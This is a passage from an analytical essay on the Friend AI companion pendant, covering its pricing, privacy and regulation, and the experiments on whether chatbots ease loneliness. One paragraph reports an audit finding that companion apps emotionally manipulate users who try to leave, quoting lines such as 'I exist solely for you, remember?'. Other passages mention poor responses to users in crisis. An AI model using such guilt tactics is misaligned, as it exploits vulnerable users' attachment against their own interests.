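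Schiffmann had little financial reason to keep people talking to the first pendant, because buyers paid once and every reply cost him money. Friend 2.0 changes this. Popa (2026) reports in *Friend’s AI pendant returns with a speaker, at double the price* that the pendant's memories of its owner last 30 days unless she pays $9.99 a month. That is about $120 a year, so after 25 months she has paid the price of the pendant again. Friend's pledge covers only updates, so the company could keep it even if the companion lost everything its owner had told it about her divorce. An owner also loses more by cancelling if she has confided in the pendant for longer.

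Friend has a decent case for charging something. Language models cost money to run, and if the company can't pay its bills, it will close and its users will lose their companions. Dot, a rival companion app, has already gone offline. A flat fee also gives Friend no reason to drag conversations out. But Friend charges for the memories, which an attached owner would find hardest to lose. It could have charged heavy users for replies instead, since Schiffmann says those are what is so expensive.

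Other companies have gone further. De Freitas cites an audit of five major AI companion platforms, which found that all of them used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave. One companion wrote "I exist solely for you, remember?" Another described itself grabbing the user's wrist. In an experiment with members of the general public, such tactics significantly increased engagement. This is evidence about the industry's incentives, and Friend may not use these tactics. Its pendant listens all day, so users have few occasions to say goodbye, and the risk of manipulation would be greater when a subscription is about to end.

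Schiffmann's remarks on flattery are a little worrying. He told Duffy that if he cared about engagement "from a company perspective", a stubborn companion would be more engaging than one that always agreed. He meant to reassure her that honesty is also good for profit. That may be true, but a company that chose honesty for profit would have reason to drop it if flattery held people's attention better.

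### A microphone among other people

Privacy between people depends partly on human limits. Diners at the next table could overhear a conversation, but they are busy with their own and will soon forget it. Register, writing at Oxford about the Friend pendant, argues that it weakens this protection for everyone nearby because it hears and stores more than its wearer can. He also considers the pendant an extra party to the conversation. If a woman tells her friend a secret while he is wearing one, she has told the pendant too, and she may hold back if she thinks it could later comment on her to him. Register suggests treating the device like a person and not bringing it to a gathering uninvited.

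Friend's terms of service make the worry worse. Roytburg found that they let the company passively record audio and video, collect facial and voice data, and train AI on it, although the first pendant has no camera. Schiffmann told her that the terms were "a bit extreme" so that he wouldn't have to keep editing them. He said that the pendant listens only when the wearer can feel it vibrate, and that "technically, it's not recording stuff", because the sound is for an AI, not a human. He also said of training on users' data that "we're not doing it yet", which leaves open the possibility that the company will do it later.

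Schiffmann's main answer is encryption. At launch, MacRumors' *New 'Friend' Necklace Offers AI Companionship* (2024) reported that the memories would stay on the necklace and not be uploaded to the cloud. A year later, Schiffmann told Duffy that they weren't uploaded to a cloud, then corrected himself, saying "it is in a sense" but that only the pendant holds the key. He said he had paid professional hackers $30,000 to try to break in, and that he didn't want courts ordering him to hand over the conversations of someone who had committed a crime.

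If the encryption works as Schiffmann describes, it protects conversations well against a thief who gets into Friend's servers. It can't cover everything, because Gemini has to receive a conversation in readable form to reply. Schiffmann also told Gothamist that Friend can't access user data, but Harrison Dupré reports that the company's privacy policy provides for using the data in research, which would require access. Either the policy permits uses that the technology prevents, or the encryption leaves more data exposed than Schiffmann suggests.

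Encryption helps the woman with the secret even less, because she objects that she never agreed to the microphone. Duffy notes that Friend's policy makes wearers responsible for obeying local recording laws and disclaims liability if they don't. Limitless, the company behind a rival pendant, required its users to notify everyone they recorded and seek their consent. Friend could adopt the same rule immediately, though many users may ignore it. The legal scholar Zahra Takhshid (2024) would go further and require "privacy frictions", which are tangible measures that alert a reasonable bystander to the device.

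That would make most gadgets less convenient, but it could deprive Friend of the context that Schiffmann thinks makes a pendant better than a chatbot. In his breakup example, the girlfriend would have to agree to the microphone before the quarrel. A chatbot on a website doesn't raise this problem, since it receives only what its user types. The objection therefore applies to Schiffmann's listening pendant rather than to AI companions in general.

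Regulators have also begun to ask questions. In October 2025 Schiffmann told Roytburg that he wasn't selling in Europe because he wanted to avoid the trouble of dealing with its regulations. By February 2026 Friend had posters all over the Paris metro. The Star's *Data fears and tech resentment greet AI wearable's Europe launch* (2026) reported that the CNIL, France's data protection authority, wanted to know where Friend keeps its data, how it protects that data, and whether it could reuse it to train AI. Schiffmann replied that Friend was "a lot more secure than the other chatbots", but declined to discuss his dealings with the French authorities. According to the French site Aruco, he admitted that the Paris campaign's success had made complying with European rules more urgent.

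### Radium necklaces

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who directs a centre for technological responsibility at Brown University, told Roytburg that Friend reminded him of radium necklaces. In the early twentieth century, jewellers put the newly discovered glowing element into pendants and sold them as chic wellness accessories, and decades later people started dying of cancer. He fears companies are rushing "intimacy machines" into people's lives with "no evidence they're safe, or even helpful".

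Customers can like a product that slowly harms them, as people who bought radium presumably did, so the grateful email from the woman with cancer and the heavy use that Schiffmann reports can't settle whether Friend is safe. The comparison with radium is unfair in one respect, because radium damages the body whatever its wearer thinks of it, and nobody has shown that AI companions harm their users so uniformly. The claim that there was "no evidence" of help was also too strong by October 2025, because researchers had already published experiments on other AI companions.

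The possible harms are still serious. Arnet mentions the parents of a sixteen-year-old who are suing OpenAI because they believe ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. De Freitas cites audits in which companion apps often responded badly to users in a mental health crisis, but also a study in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped keep them from suicide. None of this concerns Friend directly, but it suggests that a companion's behaviour in a crisis matters far more than its behaviour in an average conversation. A company with a few thousand customers will have seen few such crises.

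Schiffmann told Duffy that he expected "plenty of issues" with the technology. He told Roytburg that somebody would probably sue him one day and that "It'll be really cool to see." Such a dispute may never reach court, because Friend's terms require customers to give up jury trials and class actions and go to arbitration in San Francisco. Schiffmann's favourite comparison, to Ozempic, suggests a higher standard of evidence than he has met. Ozempic's maker had to test the drug on thousands of patients before selling it, while Schiffmann has so far offered testimonials and message counts.

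## What experiments show about AI companions and loneliness

Researchers have used other chatbots to test Schiffmann's claim that an AI companion relieves loneliness. People usually feel less lonely just after talking to one. It is much less clear that the effect lasts for weeks, and most trials that looked for a lasting benefit didn't find one.

### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiments that best support Schiffmann. In one, the researchers randomly assigned adults to spend fifteen minutes texting with an AI companion named Jessie, texting with another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Everyone answered the three-question UCLA loneliness scale before and after, based on how they felt at that moment. Average loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 points out of 100 among the 54 people who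 knowingly talked to the chatbot, and from 38.4 to 31.3 among the 46 who talked to a person. Watching YouTube made no clear difference, and doing nothing made people lonelier.

Loneliness fell by 0.25 standard deviations with the chatbot and 0.24 with the person. A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread. A drop of 0.25 would move someone from the exact middle of a group to a point where about 40% of the others were less lonely. The effect is small, but decent for 15 minutes.

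The researchers concluded that the chatbot was "on par" with a person, but groups of about fifty are too small to show that two effects are equal, and the person was an anonymous stranger doing a paid online task. The researchers also excluded about half of their 601 recruits, mostly for failing a confusing question about the survey, although the results held when they put those people back in. In another group, 32 people wrongly believed that Jessie was human, and their loneliness fell by 0.30 standard deviations. Loneliness fell nearly as much among people who knew they were talking to a machine, so the relief doesn't seem to depend on believing the chatbot is human.

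The participants had also expected to feel lonelier after talking to the chatbot than they did. This gives some support to Schiffmann's view that people will come to accept AI companions, though the gap between expectation and experience was much smaller when the researchers looked for it again a year later.

In that later experiment, people talked for fifteen minutes a day for a week to an improved Jessie, which could draw on notes from earlier conversations. The 314 who finished were less lonely after their chats than before, by an average of 5.9 points, or 0.20 standard deviations. The 362 people in the control group only answered the loneliness questions each day. After chatting, the chatbot users were less lonely than the control group, though the difference was statistically significant on only four of the seven days.

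The scores from before each chat are more informative about lasting relief, and they give no sign that it continued until the next day. If it had, the chatbot users should have begun each session less lonely than the control group. Over the week they averaged 36.6 before their chats, while the control group averaged 37.1 on day two, 35.0 on day three and 33.1 on day five. Loneliness fell gradually in both groups, perhaps because being asked about it every day felt caring, so the decline can't be attributed to the chatbot.

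The researchers' wording has become more careful. In the working paper, they wrote that the companion "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week", but in the *Journal of Consumer Research* version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), they refer to "momentary reductions in loneliness after use". In his paper on attachment, De Freitas calls the relief "acute rather than durable".

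Jessie's effect didn't build up over the week, which weakens Schiffmann's comparison with Ozempic and makes the effect more like a painkiller's. People who stop taking Ozempic tend to regain weight, but while they keep taking it, the weight loss builds up over months.

### Feeling heard

De Freitas and colleagues also tested something close to Schiffmann's idea that feeling understood helps. They had 1,381 people talk for fifteen minutes to one of three chatbots, all built on the language model GPT-4. They instructed the first, called Jessie, to be caring and friendly. The second would help with anything but gave formal, unemotional answers. The third could only do sums, convert units and correct grammar.

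Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie, 2.1 with the assistant, and not at all with the limited chatbot. Participants also rated how much the chatbot made them feel heard, for instance by taking their perspective. Jessie scored 71 out of 100 and the assistant 25. Jessie also scored higher on conversational skill, such as keeping track of context, but the gap was smaller (82 to 69).

The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through another variable. Feeling heard explained at least twice as much of Jessie's advantage as conversational skill did. This doesn't quite prove that feeling heard caused the relief, because the researchers randomly assigned only the chatbots and measured feeling heard after the chat, along with loneliness. Someone who felt better for another reason may have rated the chatbot more generously.

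Even so, the same model gave about four times as much relief when it was instructed to be caring. That supports Schiffmann's distinction between a companion and an assistant. It also makes it less likely that people simply enjoyed a distraction or felt better for writing down their troubles. According to Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), De Freitas presented later work at a business school in Bangkok in which talking to a chatbot reduced loneliness more than journaling did. None of these chatbots was built to argue with its users, so the experiments don't show whether the friction Schiffmann favours would increase the relief or reduce it.

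People may also report feeling less lonely simply because they are asked twice, fifteen minutes apart. To check this, the researchers asked another 713 people about their loneliness only once, after the chat. Those who had talked to Jessie scored 25.6 and those who had talked to the limited chatbot scored 36.9, a difference of 0.40 standard deviations. Asking twice therefore does not fully explain the relief, although the limited chatbot was a weak comparison because it would discuss only grammar and arithmetic.

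A fifteen-minute conversation that makes someone feel heard may still not amount to a relationship. The psychologist Nicholas Epley told Fortune (2026) that, in the data he was discussing, people talking to a chatbot don't get the "sense of being known" that they get from another person, and so don't come away with a meaningful connection.

### Trials that lasted for weeks

Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues at the University of British Columbia ran the student trial that Routledge cites. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that they randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks: texting with a random fellow student, texting with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence in a journal. The students took the UCLA scale before the trial and again on day 15. Only those who had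 texted another student were less lonely. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* put the reduction at about 9% for them and about 2% for each of the other groups.

The chatbot, Sam, expressed more empathy than the human partners did, and students were in a less negative mood after talking to it than after journaling. But the students showed less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li thinks showing empathy may be what was missing, because people who talk to a chatbot "never have the chance to give something back". That fits Routledge's argument about mattering, though the trial didn't test mattering separately.

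A more practical explanation is that a fellow student can invite someone to a study group or sit with them at lunch. In *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, Petrova (2026) reports that a third of the students with human partners exchanged contact details at the end. In De Freitas's single chat, the human partner was an anonymous stranger with no obvious prospect of becoming anything more. A chatbot may ease loneliness as well as a stranger does over fifteen minutes, but less well than someone who could become a friend.

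The human partners had a small advantage in the trial because each pair met briefly in person before texting. De Freitas adds that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. If it didn't, the students had to start over with it every day, which is the problem Friend's memory is supposed to solve.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, compared the chatbot Replika with a weaker alternative, word games such as Wordle. They randomly assigned 183 American adults to one or the other for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days, and analysed the 155 who finished. Loneliness on the full twenty-question UCLA scale did not differ significantly between the groups. But with fewer than eighty people in each group, the trial would more likely than not have missed a difference of 0.25 standard deviations, the size De Freitas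 and colleagues found after a single chat. The result is therefore decent evidence against a large lasting benefit but weak evidence against a small one.

The Replika users differed from the word-game players in one respect. On days 7 and 14, they agreed more strongly with statements such as "I want or need company right now", but the difference had disappeared by day 21. Bloom worried that a companion would dull the desire for company, but Replika seems to have temporarily increased it. However, the statements didn't specify human company, so some people may have wanted Replika's.

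One longer trial was more favourable to Schiffmann's argument. De Freitas cites a six-week study in which college students who used a wellness-oriented AI companion became less lonely than students who got no intervention, and felt more connected to their university. Because the comparison group got no intervention, the study can't show whether a journal would have worked as well. In the Canadian trial, the chatbot did no better than writing one sentence a day.

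Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these trials, a collaboration between MIT and OpenAI described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The participants' loneliness fell very slightly, and so did the amount they socialised with other people. The trial had no chatbot-free group, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes, as the researchers acknowledge.

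People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the four weeks than lighter users, even after the researchers adjusted for how lonely they had been at the start. They also socialised less and depended more on the chatbot. But the participants chose how long to talk, so longer use may not have caused the loneliness. A woman whose closest friend moved away in the second week, for example, might well have felt lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more.

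The researchers randomly assigned the topic of conversation and whether people typed or spoke. In the March 2025 version of the paper, they reported that people who spoke to ChatGPT were slightly less lonely than those who typed. In a later version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, they found no significant effects from any of the assigned conditions. So this trial gives little reason to expect Friend 2.0's voice to relieve loneliness better than the first pendant's texts.

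### Following people for a year

None of the randomised trials covered here lasted a year, so the longer-term evidence comes from surveys of people who choose how much to use a chatbot. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for twelve months. When people increased their use of chatbots for company, they tended to be lonelier later, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation.

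A broader measure of social connection gave a different result. People who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected. Folk told 404 Media that chatbot use had a small effect on later isolation, and that isolation had an effect of about the same size on later chatbot use. He suggested that chatbots may be "social junk food", pleasant at the time but less nourishing than people. The surveys are compatible with that, but he and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. Both also worked on the student trial, so the two studies are not entirely independent.

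Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, looked more directly at displacement, in which a machine provides time or help that would otherwise have come from people. They surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to AI characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

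Both links were weak, and the researchers measured well-being rather than loneliness. They also measured chatbot use and time with people in the same follow-up survey, so the order of events is uncertain. Some people may have used Character.AI more because they had already stopped seeing their friends. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants didn't answer the follow-up survey, so those who did may not be typical.

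### Two weeks without ChatGPT

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI use affects loneliness by having people give it up. They randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least fifteen minutes a day to go without AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. Software enforced the ban by blocking more than thirty assistants.

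Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group. If a hundred of these users were ranked by loneliness, a change of that size would move someone in the middle about four places towards the less lonely end. That person might not notice the change, but it could matter across everyone who uses ChatGPT. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey.

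The fourteen-day group also reported seeing people in person more often and feeling better supported, which suggests how the ban might have reduced loneliness. Nearly 8% of their written answers mentioned turning to people for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from AI, but 42% described little or no change in their social lives. Everyone knew how long they had to go without AI, and some in the fourteen-day group may have expected the break to help them.

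The experiment provides little evidence about AI companions, because about 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only about 3% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. It instead tests whether using AI as a tool displaces contact with people. For example, someone who asks ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet instead of asking a colleague misses a chance to chat.

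Schiffmann could even cite this against the productivity products he dislikes, since they seem to do a small amount of social harm that their makers don't advertise. Whether a companion does more is a separate question. It might displace more human contact than a spreadsheet helper because it offers company itself, or less if its owner mostly talks to it late at night, when there is nobody to call.

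### The people in the trials, and the missing pendant

The average participant in the four-week ChatGPT trial was moderately lonely, and most of the Canadian students were not severely lonely when they began. As first-semester students, they also had hundreds of possible friends nearby. Dunn told UBC News that AI companions might be more valuable to isolated people with fewer alternatives, such as elderly adults.

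There is some evidence that AI companions can ease loneliness. Sasin reports from De Freitas's presentation that lonelier people got more relief. Part of this pattern may be statistical, because people with very high loneliness scores on one questionnaire tend to score closer to the average on the next, and people with low scores have little room to improve.

*The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier survey of Character.AI users, had less encouraging results. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, intense use was associated with lower well-being among people with small social networks, especially those who had come for companionship. Both findings could be true, since a conversation may comfort isolated people for an hour even if they remain unhappy overall. A survey taken at one time also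 can't show whether the chatbot made them unhappier.

None of these experiments used Friend or any other wearable. Participants talked to a chatbot in sessions, mostly by typing and usually for a few minutes a day. Even the heaviest user in the four-week ChatGPT trial averaged less than 28 minutes a day, whereas Schiffmann reports near-constant messaging among Friend's users. The trials therefore can't show what happens when a companion listens all day and speaks up on its own. A pendant that picks up on a bad meeting might make its owner feel heard without having to explain, but one that misinterprets what it picks up, as Roytburg's did, could have the opposite effect. The pendant is also present when its owner is with other people, so it could interrupt or discourage conversations that a chatbot on a website wouldn't affect.
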